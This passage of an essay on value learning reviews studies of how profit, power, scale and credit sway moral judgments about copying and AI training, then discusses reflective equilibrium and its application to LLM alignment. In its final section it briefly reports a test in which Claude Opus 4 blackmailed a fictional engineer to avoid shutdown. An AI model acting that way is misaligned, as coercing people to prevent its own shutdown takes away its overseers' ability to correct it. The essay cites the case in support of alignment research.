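It would be better to collect a person's judgments before asking for their reasons. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms. Asking for reasons first might therefore change the judgments we are trying to explain.

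Even people who know a principle well can be unsure whether to accept it. Cushman and Greene report a test of about 280 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. Some first judged a case in which someone kills a person by redirecting a threat, and then one in which someone uses a person's body to stop the threat. Others saw the cases in the opposite order. Afterwards, those who had seen the redirection case first were about 30% more likely to say they accepted the doctrine of double effect. The effect was just as strong among those with a PhD who specialised in ethics.

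## Do profit, power and scale change what people judge to be wrong?

Many people who judge Ned more harshly than Oscar can't say why. Profit, power and scale are much easier to name. Someone who excuses a film download but condemns a company for training AI on artists' work could cite any of them as the reason. Researchers have used contrast cases to test whether these features actually affect judgments.

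If the verdicts differ, we still need to know why. Suppose people object more when a company makes money from copying. Profit may matter to them in itself (a value). They may care only about harm and treat profit as a fairly reliable sign of it (a proxy). Or they may treat profit as a sign of harm when it isn't one (a factual error). A learner should handle each case differently.

| Why profit changes the verdict | The person finds out that a for-profit and a non-profit project did equal harm | What a learner should do |
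|---|---|---|
| Value | Still objects more to the for-profit project | Count profit separately from harm |
| Proxy | Judges the two alike | Use profit to estimate harm until better evidence arrives |
| Factual error | Judges the two alike | Keep the concern about harm, but estimate the harm correctly |

Suppose a person rates for-profit AI projects 4 points lower than non-profit ones. If the person objects to profit itself, a learner should subtract 4 points from every for-profit project, however little harm it does. But perhaps the person subtracts one point for each unit of harm, and believes that for-profit projects do 6 units on average and non-profit ones 2. Then a for-profit project known to do only 2 units should get the same rating as an average non-profit one. If for-profit projects actually do 3 units on average and non-profit ones do 2, the person has made a factual error, and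 the learner should subtract 1 point instead of 4 when it has no other information about a project.

We can't tell from a person's answers whether they object to profit as a proxy for harm or because of a factual error, since in both cases the objection disappears once they know the actual harm. We also need to know how much harm for-profit projects do.

### Profit

*Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports telephone surveys of randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver, in which different people heard contrasting versions of a question. In one question, a small company in an area with severe unemployment cut its workers' wages by 5%. When the company was making money, 77% called this unfair, but when it was losing money, only 32% did. In another, a store found one last Cabbage Patch doll a week before Christmas and auctioned it. The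 share who called this unfair fell from 74% to 21% when the proceeds went to UNICEF.

Customers had to bid against each other for the doll in both versions, so harm to customers can't explain the second result. But the UNICEF version also helps children, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from that and how much from removing the profit.

People don't object to every profit. When a factory's costs fell by $20 a table and it kept its price unchanged, 53% thought this acceptable. Kahneman and colleagues infer a narrower principle, that a firm may protect its usual profit but may not increase it by making customers or workers worse off than under the existing terms. This explains why 83% thought it unfair for a photocopying shop to cut an employee's wage from $9 an hour to the new going rate of $7, but only 27% thought it unfair to hire a replacement at $7. Someone who applied the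 same principle to AI training would object to a company that took commissions from working illustrators, but not necessarily to one that made money without taking any of their work.

Wording partly determines what people see as a loss. In a survey, 62% called a 7% wage cut unfair when there was no inflation, but only 22% called a 5% raise unfair when inflation was 12%, although workers' buying power fell by about the same amount in both cases. Someone who cares how well workers can live but objects only to the cut has probably overlooked inflation. So a fairness judgment can combine a real value with a factual error, and a learner that copied the whole judgment would learn both.

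Profit can also make a good deed look worse. In *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014), participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. One group read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and rated him less moral (4.75 on a scale from 1 to 9) than a second group, who read that she worked at a coffee shop (5.62). A third group read both stories and rated him about the same in each (5.11 and 5.33). They also thought he did more good at the shelter.

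The researchers think the man at the shelter looks bad because the shelter reminds people of selfless volunteers, while nobody would compare the man at the coffee shop with a volunteer. They tested this explanation using the example of a business owner who spent millions to attract customers.

| What participants read | He donated the money to charity | He spent the money on advertising |
|---|---|---|
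| Only what he did | 5.70 | 6.34 |
| A reminder that he could have done the other | 6.53 | 5.49 |

The reminder reversed the result. A preregistered replication with 501 people, also called *Tainted altruism*, confirmed this experiment and another in which participants chose a fundraiser. In the original version of the second experiment, people who imagined running a charity gave up an average of about $173,000 in donations to avoid a fundraiser who would profit from the event, compared with $59,000 for people who imagined raising money for a corporation.

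If people firmly believed that self-interest spoils charity, a two-sentence reminder shouldn't reverse their ratings. Their objection seems to depend on which alternative they happen to think of, so it looks more like a constructed preference than a hidden principle. The reminder isn't neutral, because it draws attention to the money that charity would have lost. But a learner given only the ratings in the first row would conclude that people want businesses to advertise instead of giving to charity, which few people would accept if they saw it written down.

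The best candidate for a factual error comes from *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017), in which American participants thought that hypothetical organisations did more harm when they were labelled "for-profit" than when they were labelled "non-profit". Prompting people to think about a firm's long-run incentives weakened the belief that profit conflicts with the good of society, while prompting them to think about the short run had no effect. *We have an ingrained anti-profit bias* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that people also assumed more profitable firms behaved worse, although expert assessments showed the opposite.

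If those assessments are right, people who treat high profits as a sign of bad conduct have the relationship backwards. But the assessments are about firms in general. A particular AI company may still harm artists, and someone who knows how it trains its models doesn't need to guess from its profits. People who think it wrong to profit from others may also decide that a company is bad first and then assume that it does harm, as some people may have done with Julie and Mark.

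We could separate these explanations by describing two AI models trained on the same pictures, with the same effect on illustrators' incomes. One company sells its model, and the other gives its model away. Someone who still objects more to the company that sells probably cares about profit itself.

### Power

People object strongly to exploiting someone's dependence. Kahneman and colleagues described a landlord who raised the rent by an extra $40 a month because he learned that the tenant had taken a job very close to the house and was unlikely to move. Of the 157 respondents, 91% called this unfair. Only 25% called it unfair when a landlord raised the rent to cover higher costs, even though that tenant lived on a fixed income and would have to move out.

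The second tenant seems to suffer more, so respondents weren't simply judging by harm. But the first landlord gains from the rent increase while the second only covers costs, so we can't tell from these two cases whether respondents were reacting to power or profit.

Each landlord rents out one small house, so neither is powerful in the usual sense. The first has power over the tenant only because the tenant would rather not leave. That suggests a principle against exploiting people who can't easily go elsewhere, which is different from one against large organisations taking from small ones. A big studio that copies a small director's film for its staff breaks the second principle, but it breaks the first only if the director depends on the studio. A learner that merged the two into a single principle about power would get some of these cases wrong.

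In *AI Artists on the Stand*, Avery and Schuster (2025) varied the size of a business accused of copyright infringement. Participants read that the business had commissioned advertising images in the style of a painter, Jessica Cassatt, who sued. They then rated from 0 to 6 how strongly they agreed that, as jurors, they would rule against the business.

| Who made the image | Large company (first study) | Small business (second study) |
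|---|---|---|
| A human designer | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| An AI system | 3.20 | 2.77 |

Participants were about 0.4 points harsher on the large company, whoever made the image. We would expect this if company size matters to people, but the difference could have another cause, because the researchers ran the studies three months apart with different participants and didn't design them to compare company sizes.

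People may also judge large companies more harshly because of what usually comes with size, such as the money to pay artists and products that can reach more of the artists' customers. If ability to pay is what matters, a learner should judge a start-up with ten employees and a billion dollars in the bank as harshly as a large company, but it should be more lenient with the start-up if size matters in itself.

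### Scale

People can take scale into account by asking what would happen if everyone did the same thing. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, found that adults and children judge some new situations this way. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of related research, describes one of their tasks. Someone in a fishing community wants to use a new kind of hook. If only a few people use it, the lake has enough fish for everyone, but if too many do, the fish population collapses. One person using the hook does no damage, but it may still seem wrong because of what would happen if many others used it too.

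This principle doesn't easily explain the two verdicts on copying. If nobody paid for films, studios couldn't afford to make them, so under this principle the download seems wrong as well as the AI training. The download is acceptable only if few people want to do the same. Suppose three million people want to see a film, and the studio needs one million of them to pay. The studio can survive if 50,000 people would like to download the film for free and all of them do, but not if 2.5 million would like to and do.

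A person who follows this principle could therefore excuse downloading because they are wrong about how common it is. Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2026) note in *The Property in Intellectual Property* that 51% of European adults and 72% of minors illegally downloaded or streamed content in 2014. The learner should keep the principle and correct the person's estimate. That could change the verdict on the film, even though the person seemed quite sure of it.

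People can also care about how much one wrongdoer does. A company that copies a million pictures may seem worse than one that copies a hundred, even if nobody else follows. But people are often poor at taking amounts into account. Kahneman and colleagues asked people about a grocery chain that charged more in the one town where it had no competition. When prices were 5% higher, 76% of respondents called this unfair, and the answers didn't differ significantly when prices were 10% or 15% higher.

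Darcy and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They described one plagiarist who passed off someone's work as his own to a single friend, and another who did this to six friends. Of 163 participants, 72% said the second had behaved worse.

The two results may be compatible. Each of Kahneman's respondents heard about only one price increase, while Darcy's participants saw both plagiarists and had to pick one. Darcy and colleagues point out that having to pick can make a slight difference look important. Someone may also think that any overcharge is unfair and that a larger one is worse, but a count of "unfair" answers would not show this.

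A learner shouldn't infer that people don't care about scale just because they rate small and large cases similarly when they see each one alone. It could show them both cases together to find out which they think is worse, but it wouldn't learn by how much. A company that copies ten thousand times as many pictures isn't necessarily ten thousand times as bad. If a person cares about scale only because more copying does more harm to artists, the learner can estimate that harm directly. Copying a thousand pictures by one struggling illustrator might then be worse than copying a million holiday photos.

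### Taking things and taking credit

Besides profit, power and scale, the two verdicts could also be explained by whether the owner keeps what was taken, as a studio does when someone downloads a film. The economists Joy Buchanan and Bart Wilson tested whether this matters in a computer game in which players could take two kinds of goods from each other. Taking a seed left its owner without it, while taking a disc only made a copy. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Summary of You Wouldn't Steal a Car* (2026), players called taking seeds stealing and often urged others to stop, but they never told anyone to stop copying discs. One player reasoned, "ok so disks cant be stolen so everyone take copies."

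This supports a principle against depriving people of what they have. The principle explains the lenient verdict on the film but not the harsh one on the company, since artists also keep their pictures when a company trains on them. To condemn the company by this principle, the person would have to think that it takes something else from artists, such as customers.

The game also differed from many disputes over AI because players couldn't take credit for someone else's work. Econlib's *Everyone Take Copies* explains that each disc had its maker's colour, so everyone could see who had created it. This may be why players tolerated copying, or they may have tolerated it because they had known no other arrangement. In an earlier experiment by Buchanan and Wilson, described in Economist Writing Every Day's *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (2023), players who had never had protection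 against copying didn't call copying theft. But after the researchers gave players protection and then took it away, one player complained, "stop re-selling my colors or ill stop making". This is only one complaint, and the player may have objected to losing a right, to other people's profits, or to both.

Darcy and colleagues tested the role of credit directly. They argue that people can share an idea without losing it, but that credit is harder to share, because an audience that credits a copier takes credit away from the creator. Each of their 1,355 American participants judged one case. The table gives example cases and the share of participants who found each kind unacceptable.

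| What someone does | Legal? | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a colleague's story as their own | No | 95% |
| Publishes a story using a plot that a colleague told them | Yes | 94% |
| Publishes a forgotten novel by a long-dead author as their own | Yes | 93% |
| Submits an AI-written story as their own | Unclear | 86% |
| Takes credit for a book that they hired someone to write | Yes | 85% |
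| Publishes a racist novel under a pen name | Yes | 82% |
| Publishes an uplifting novel under a pen name | Yes | 7% |
| Posts fan fiction and credits the original author | No | 4% |

The verdicts depend much more on whether someone took credit for another person's work than on whether it was legal. The dead novelist can't lose any income, and the ghostwriter agreed to the arrangement, but most people still condemned those who took the credit. People don't seem to object to every false name, since hardly anyone minded the pen name on the uplifting novel. The racist novel is weaker evidence because it also justified terrorism, so participants may have been condemning the book rather than the pen name.

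The fan fiction case doesn't separate credit from other reasons to approve. Its writer named the original author, but he also wrote a new story and gave it away, so someone who cares only about profit could approve of it. We would learn more from fan fiction sold with full credit, and from a plagiarised story given away. Darcy and colleagues suggest a similar test with a band that earns a lot by playing other people's songs. They don't claim that credit is the only thing people care about.

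Silver and Shaw report in *No Harm, Still Foul* that people condemn some plagiarism even when the original creator benefits from it, so credit isn't just a proxy for lost income. But plagiarism also misleads the audience about who is talented, and people may object to that harm. We could test this by asking about a plagiarist whose audience already knows who did the work. If people still object, credit is more likely to matter to them in itself.

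A concern for credit fits both verdicts in the running example. A downloaded film still names its director, but an image generator can produce a picture in an illustrator's style without naming the illustrator. A person who objects to the missing credit should be less troubled by a company that credits the artists whose work it uses, even if it doesn't pay them. They should also object if the downloader removes the film's credits and presents it as their own. If the learner assumed instead that the person cared about profit, it would recommend paying the artists, and the person would still be unhappy if nobody named them.

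### When a machine makes the picture

Avery and Schuster held profit, company size and the picture constant. In their first study, 397 Americans read that either a human designer or an AI system had made a company's advertising image. In both versions, the maker had broad knowledge of art, including Jessica Cassatt's paintings. Participants also read that copyright doesn't protect an artist's style.

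People who thought an AI had made the image were more likely to rule against the company, as the earlier table shows. On the same scale from 0 to 6, they also agreed less that using the image in advertising was fair (2.05, against 2.91 among those who thought a human designer had made it) and that the image had taken more effort to make than the original (1.19 against 2.32). These answers suggest a principle that people who build on someone else's work should put in work of their own.

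An earlier experiment by Balganesh and colleagues, which Avery and Schuster describe, also suggests that labour matters. Participants were more likely to find a copy "substantially similar" to an original if they had read that the original took a lot of work. Whether the copy hurt sales of the original made no significant difference, so participants don't seem to have been treating labour as a proxy for lost sales.

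But the amount of work behind a picture can't change how similar it is to another. Balganesh and colleagues think participants saw more similarity because they wanted to punish the copier. In Avery and Schuster's study, too, participants saw more similarity when they thought an AI had made the image (3.32 against 2.60). People may have good reasons to disapprove of the AI version, but a learner that took their answers literally would learn something false about the images. The learner should ask people separately whether two pictures look alike and whether it was wrong to make the second.

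Participants may also have judged the AI more harshly because they thought it would put designers out of work, which would make the use of AI a proxy for harm. Some may have believed that image generators paste together pieces of existing pictures, which isn't how they normally work. If correcting that belief made people as lenient with the AI as with the designer, the factual error would explain much of the difference.

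People don't mark down everything that involves AI. In *Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?*, Kamper, Lin and Holyoak (2025) told 235 students that a digital artist had created an image, with either AI or ordinary design tools, and then altered it by hand. The students rated how much the second version added to the first, from 1 to 5. Their ratings rose from 1.05 for no change to 3.66 for a dramatic change, and hardly depended on whether the first image came from an AI. But the artist was reworking his own image, and the students were judging how much he had contributed, not whether he had wronged anyone. Their answers are therefore compatible with people objecting to AI only when someone else's work is at stake.

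Learning how AI art is made can lead people to judge it more harshly. In Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* (2026), the researcher Ionela Bara describes an experiment in which 100 people judged AI images in the style of an Impressionist painter. Half of them first read a short explanation of how AI systems learn from large collections of art. They found the images less morally acceptable than the others did, especially when someone earned money or acclaim from them, but no less attractive. Bhattacharjee's prompts had the opposite effect, making people think better of profit. A learner therefore can't assume that an objection will fade once the person knows more. The explanation may also have suggested to participants that something was wrong, as a list of possible disasters might have done for readers of the story about the cousins.

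People also distinguish between those who contribute to an AI image. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, held an AI art competition with 432 participants. Participants were more willing to give authorship and rights to the system's users, and to the artists whose work had trained it, than to the company that developed it. They may have thought the company contributed less creative work, or they may not have wanted a company to have those rights. We could separate these explanations by asking about a programmer who built the system alone.

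Participants in the competition also had something to gain. They didn't favour themselves when asked who should hold hypothetical rights to their images, but they judged their own images much more favourably than other people's when real prize money was at stake. Similarly, someone may sincerely say that saving money makes no difference to whether downloading a copy is wrong, yet become more lenient when they would otherwise have to pay.

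## When a principle and a judgment about a case clash, which should give way?

Suppose someone's objection to AI training turns out to depend on profit, and they are happy to say so. They might still object when a charity trains a model on artists' work and gives the model away, which conflicts with their principle. They could then give up the principle, change it, or decide that they were wrong about the charity. The dominant method in moral philosophy is to seek reflective equilibrium by changing either the principle or the judgment, whichever we are less willing to keep, until the two fit each other.

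### From logic to ethics

The idea comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's work on logic. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a 1955 book chapter, he argues that we justify a deduction by showing that it follows the general rules of deduction, and justify the rules by checking that they produce deductions we accept. We change a rule if it leads to a deduction we refuse to accept, and we reject a deduction if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. This is circular, but Goodman thought the circle was a good one because we can use each to correct the other.

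John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium. Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Rawls started from considered judgments, which people make confidently when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. These judgments can be about single cases or general matters, such as whether religious intolerance is unjust.

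We can try one round of this on the copying example. The person who excuses the film download might want a free film, so we ask about a stranger's download instead. Suppose they still excuse it and still condemn the company. They propose the principle that copying without paying is wrong when the copier makes a profit, which fits both verdicts. Then we ask about the charity. The principle permits what the charity does, but the person is sure it is wrong, because illustrators would lose the same amount of work. So they change the principle to say that copying is wrong when it takes customers away from the maker.

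The new principle fits the person's judgments about the company and the charity. It also fits their judgment about the stranger, if the stranger would never have paid to see the film. But it implies that downloading a film instead of buying a ticket is wrong, and the person had been excusing people who do that. The person is less sure of that judgment than of the new principle, so this time they give up the judgment.

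The person's principles and judgments now fit each other, but they could all be wrong. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (Daniels, 2010; first published in 1979), Norman Daniels argues that principles and judgments alone can't justify a moral theory unless we give the judgments a privileged status. He adds background theories, such as theories about what a person is or how societies work, which makes this the "wide" version of the method. In our example, the person would need to find out from economics whether image generators really take work from illustrators.

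Daniels requires background theories to have some support of their own. If someone believes that AI training harms illustrators only because they already condemn the training, that belief doesn't strengthen their case against it.

### What an exception costs

Critics have long complained that all this is too vague to be a method. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, respond with a model that a computer can run. An agent has commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles. Three measures determine how good the combination is:

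- account: how closely the theory's consequences match the agent's commitments
- systematicity: how much the theory implies with how few principles
- faithfulness: how many of the agent's starting commitments survive

The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one:

score = w₁ × account + w₂ × systematicity + w₃ × faithfulness

Each measure is one minus the square of a fraction. If N is the number of sentences the agent is considering, then:

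account = 1 − (misfits / N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((principles − 1) / consequences)²

faithfulness = 1 − (starting commitments given up / N)²

A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as one misfit. A consequence that the agent hasn't yet accepted counts as only 0.3 of a misfit, which encourages the agent to accept what follows from their theory. The agent picks the best theory for their current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes, which always happens eventually because the score never falls.

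To see how the weights resolve a clash, suppose a person is considering six sentences, of which two are possible principles and four are verdicts about cases. The strict rule is that copying without paying is always wrong, and the looser rule is that it is wrong if the copy is for more than private viewing. The person at first thinks it is wrong for the company to train its model, for the downloader to charge the neighbours, and for the big studio to show a small director's film to its staff, but fine for someone to download a film and watch it. The looser rule implies the first three verdicts but doesn't settle the fourth.

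| What the person does | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Lost from a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an exception, by making "the film download is fine" a second principle | 1 | 35/36 | 1 | w₂/36 |
| Drops the judgment, by keeping one rule and giving up the verdict on the film | 1 | 1 | 35/36 | w₃/36 |
| Lives with the misfit, by keeping the looser rule and a verdict that it doesn't explain | 35/36 | 1 | 1 | w₁/36 |

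The person does best by sacrificing whichever measure has the smallest weight. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues give account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10, so the person would drop the judgment, which sacrifices faithfulness. If we swap the weights on systematicity and faithfulness, the person would sacrifice systematicity instead by adding the exception to the principle.

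An exception is easier to justify when it covers more judgments. Suppose the person also excuses copying a song and a game for private use, and considers the general principle that private copying is fine. There are now nine sentences. With the original weights, adding this principle carries a penalty of 0.55/81, or about 0.007. Giving up all three lenient verdicts carries a penalty of 0.10 × 9/81, or about 0.011, because the penalty grows with the square of the number of judgments lost. Dropping two and leaving the third in conflict carries a penalty of about 0.009. The exception is now the best choice. This seems right, since a distinction that explains three judgments looks more like a hidden principle than one that explains only one.

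The model counts principles without measuring how complicated each one is. If we write "copying is wrong, except for private viewing" as one sentence, the exception adds nothing to the count. Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping complicated or artificial principles off the list of sentences. But then someone has to decide which principles are artificial, just as someone had to decide which differences between options should count.

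A preference for simple theories can also make people give up judgments that never conflicted. In one of the modellers' examples, an agent starts with five consistent judgments that no single principle can explain all of. The agent adopts two principles, which explain four of the judgments and reverse the fifth. One of these principles explains only itself, so the agent drops it as a principle and then as a judgment, which leaves three of the original five.

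Which one gives way depends as much on the list of sentences as on the weights. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) gives an example with three judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages, a bystander may divert a trolley from five people to one, and a bystander must not shove a man in front of the trolley to save five. The only general principle on the list is that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the agent adopts this principle and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong, although most people think it permissible.

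The agent gives up this judgment because the list contains no better principle. Suppose we add a version of the means principle that permits saving five people by an act that kills one only if the death is a side effect. This version explains all three judgments, so the agent could adopt it and keep them all. The model can only choose among principles already on the list, so it can't come up with this one itself.

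### Do different people end up in the same place?

Freivogel ran the model from thousands of random starting points. Of the 13,621 that led to a full equilibrium, in which theory and commitments match exactly, 77% led to only one. Among 2,444 pairs of agents who started with different judgments about the same topic and each had a single equilibrium, only 27% reached the same one. The process did bring agents closer together, raising the share of pairs whose views could be combined without contradiction from 7% to 31%.

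Some critics say this method can justify anything. Freivogel tested this on 30 randomly generated topics, using all 2,186 possible starting points for each, and typically found only 22 equilibria. So the method rules out most combinations of views. But on every topic, each sentence belonged to some equilibrium, and so did its negation, so someone who wants to defend a particular verdict can always find a starting point that leads to it.

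Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model and found much less agreement. Their agents consider cases one at a time, as people usually do. When a principle and an intuition clash, an agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or change how strictly they apply it. Groups of ten agents who started with different principles reached nearly ten different equilibria. Even agents who started with the same principle tended to diverge, especially if they had intuitions about many cases. They came close to agreeing only when they also shared other features, such as the order of the cases and the way they handled clashes.

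The two models differ in ways that could explain this. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents never reconsider a case they have settled, so an early choice limits all the later ones. They also don't look for theories that explain more with fewer principles, and Freivogel thinks this search increased agreement in his simulations. The agents don't talk to each other in either model. Still, if real people resemble Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents, a system that asks someone to resolve their own conflicts could learn a different principle depending on which case it raises first.

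### Does a newly discovered distinction deserve respect?

The philosopher Frances Kamm looks for the kind of principle that was missing from Freivogel's list. She invents long series of cases that differ in small ways and treats her firm judgments about them as evidence of principles nobody has formulated yet. If we think that Oscar may throw the switch and Ned may not, but can't say why, she would tell us to keep looking for the principle before we give up either verdict. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a broader tradition in which philosophers carefully examine moral intuitions to reveal a deep structure of belief.

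Peter Singer and Joshua Greene think we should first ask what causes our judgments about cases. In a 2001 study, Greene and colleagues found that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered pushing a man off a footbridge than when they considered diverting a trolley. Singer, quoted by Knight, offers an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could kill only at close range, so we evolved a strong emotional reaction to that kind of killing, but killing by throwing a switch has been possible only for the last century or two. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago, so he concludes that we shouldn't base moral theories on such reactions.

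This argument relies on a claim about what causes the judgment and a claim that the cause is morally irrelevant. The causal claim needs separate evidence for each distinction. For instance, even a complete explanation of our reaction to physical contact wouldn't show that the means principle is mistaken.

The second claim is a moral judgment, so brain imaging can't establish it. Singer has to trust his own judgment that the method of killing doesn't matter while distrusting other people's judgment that it does. He could reply that his judgment is less emotional. But evolution presumably also shaped our concern for saving lives, so an evolutionary origin can't be enough to discredit a judgment. The argument is most convincing when people themselves reject the factor that influenced their judgment, as some participants did with the contact principle.

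Knight describes Folke Tersman's reply that the wide version of the method can absorb Singer's criticism. If Singer's theory persuades us, we can treat it as a background theory and revise the judgments it discredits. Singer complains that a method which can absorb any criticism is "close to vacuous". The philosopher T. M. Scanlon largely accepts this description but points out that the method still rules out deciding in advance that one class of judgments must count, or that another must not.

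I would draw a modest conclusion for value learning from this exchange.

A learner could keep a new distinction provisionally and discount it only on good evidence that it has a cause the person would reject. For example, if someone objects to profit only when they have reason to envy the person who profits, they might agree that their objection was not about profit.

### When the distinction is an excuse

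People sometimes know what drives their choices but would rather not admit it. In *A Model of Justification*, Ridout (2020) assumes that people have true preferences but limit themselves to options that a good and reasonable person might choose. They then pick the one they like best.

Ridout illustrates this with a 1979 experiment by Snyder and colleagues, in which people chose between two rooms showing films. One room was empty, and a person in a wheelchair was sitting in the other. People typically chose the empty room when the films were different, but not when they were the same. Ridout imagines someone whose true ranking is:

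film 1 alone > film 2 alone > film 1 with the stranger

If both rooms show film 1, this person sits with the stranger, because the only reason to choose the empty room would be to avoid them. If the stranger's room shows film 1 and the empty room shows film 2, they choose the empty room, since a good person might simply prefer film 2. But if both rooms are empty, they choose film 1. These choices form a cycle, like Maurice's. We could test the model's prediction that, if all three options are available, the person will choose film 2 alone, although they would enjoy film 1 alone more.

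This person's stated taste in films changes to favour whichever room is empty. We could make them look consistent by describing the options more finely, but they would still have no principle about films. Ridout describes a similar pattern in a 2004 hiring study by Norton and colleagues. Participants favoured a man over a woman for a traditionally male job whether he had more education or more experience, and each time they cited the one he had more of.

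Someone who downloads films could do the same. They might say that a big studio can afford the loss, then say that copying takes nothing away from anyone when they want a small director's film. Both reasons are respectable, so examining them one at a time might not reveal a problem. It would be better to ask about cases where the person's stated reason goes against what they want. If they care about what the owner can afford, they should be willing to pay the small director.

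Asking related questions together can also help. In a 2010 experiment by Haisley and Weber, people were more willing to leave a stranger with a lottery for small prizes when the odds were unknown, as though the stranger might enjoy the uncertainty. They mostly stopped doing this when they had just chosen known odds over unknown ones, because they could no longer pretend to like uncertainty.

Even a learner that could separate the true preference from the excuse would still have to decide which standard to follow. The person in the cinema may avoid strangers in wheelchairs and wish they didn't, or may only be afraid of what others will think. Ridout's model allows for both. Ridout cites a 2010 study by Hamman and colleagues in which people made blatantly selfish decisions when an agent carried them out. People might delegate to an AI assistant in the same way, so their requests could reveal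 preferences they would be ashamed to defend.

### Prejudices that fit together

A more basic objection to reflective equilibrium is that it can leave a consistent bigot's views unchanged, because a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. Knight traces this objection to Richard Brandt, who argued that believing something firmly gives us no reason to think it is credible.

We can show this in Beisbart and colleagues' model. Suppose someone accepts a single principle, and their starting judgments are exactly its consequences. Account, systematicity and faithfulness then all equal one, so the person has a perfect score whatever the weights, and nothing needs to change. This is true whether the principle is that everyone deserves equal respect or that one group deserves more than the others.

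Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the model with simpler procedures, such as keeping all your starting judgments if they are consistent and otherwise dropping one at random. The model did better for some choices of weights, mainly those that favour account and systematicity. Here "better" means things like moving further from the starting point and removing more inconsistencies, none of which shows that the final judgments are morally better than the original ones.

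Defenders of the wide version reply that prejudices often depend on factual claims. Someone who thinks women shouldn't vote because they can't understand politics has to account for the evidence that they can. This reply works well for that kind of prejudice, but not for someone who cares less about other people without making any factual mistake. Knight compares such a person to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who may reach unreasonable results while seeming to follow scientific procedure. The method may not be to blame for such cases, but they show that reaching equilibrium can't guarantee good values. Scanlon accepts this, and says we can recognise that someone has followed the method conscientiously without concluding that they are justified in accepting the result.

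Leaving out hesitant judgments, as Rawls suggested, could make matters worse. Knight imagines someone with far-right views who is also somewhat drawn to equality and liberty, but with little confidence. Discarding the judgments this person is unsure about would remove the ones most likely to change their mind. A learning system that discarded hesitant answers as noise would lose the same judgments.

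### Do values form a system?

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives reasons to doubt our assumption so far that a better fit between principles and judgments is a sign of progress. Facts about the world support each other, so we can use some of them to work out others. For example, if a noughts-and-crosses board has one cross, and it is in the middle row but not in the centre or on the right, we can work out that it is on the left. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that truths form a "relatively simple web" and that lies don't fit into it. If so, a language model could in principle use the web to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data.

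Queloz argues that this may not work for values. Value pluralists think that genuine values can conflict without any deeper principle that resolves the conflict. Someone may value both wide access to culture and a decent living for artists, and neither value implies how much of one to give up for the other. To the extent that pluralists are right, a model can't deduce missing values from the ones it knows, and a judgment that doesn't fit isn't necessarily an error. Queloz concludes that we should rely less on language models for practical decisions, because people have to play a larger part in resolving such conflicts.

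If Queloz is right, giving systematicity a high weight is risky. The agent who gave up two of five consistent judgments for a simpler theory may have lost two real values. But pluralism doesn't justify every mismatch. Herb could also claim to have conflicting values, so a pluralist still needs a way to tell a real conflict from an excuse.

Someone who doubts that there are moral truths might ask why we should look for principles at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the policy of doing whatever seems right in each case, which would fit our intuitions perfectly. One objection is that slaveholders could have followed the same policy, so it does nothing to correct bad intuitions. Another is that it gives no guidance in new cases where we have no intuition. Carlsmith doesn't find the second objection fully satisfying, since people can often wait until a case comes up and then decide.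 A machine acting for someone may not be able to wait, so it needs principles more than the person does.

### Training a language model as reflective equilibrium

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) argues that AI developers already use something like Rawls's method. They start with messy human judgments, filter them, propose general principles, test the results and repeat. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles called a constitution.

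The main difference, according to Brophy, is that the adjustment goes in only one direction. When he wrote the paper, developers kept the constitution fixed during training, although a model could interpret it flexibly, much as the US Supreme Court can reinterpret the Constitution without amending it. Brophy would give the principles a lot of weight but let developers revise them when they clash with firm judgments. If a constitution required a model to treat all unpaid copying as wrong, and most people firmly rejected that verdict on private downloads, the developers would have a reason to look for a missing distinction instead of training the model to ignore the disagreement.

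Brophy motivates the proposal with a test from May 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. He takes this as evidence that training a model to give acceptable answers isn't enough. That may be right, but the test doesn't show that revisable principles would have prevented the blackmail.

In Rawls's version, one person holds both the principles and the judgments and can change either, but in AI training, raters supply the judgments, a company writes the principles, and the training process changes the model. Knight raises a similar problem for philosophers who test their theories against the public's judgments, because the public never gets to revise those judgments in light of the theories. Most raters never see the principle that their answer contradicts, so developers can't tell whether the raters would give up the answer or reject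 the principle.

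## What do people change when they are shown that their judgments conflict?

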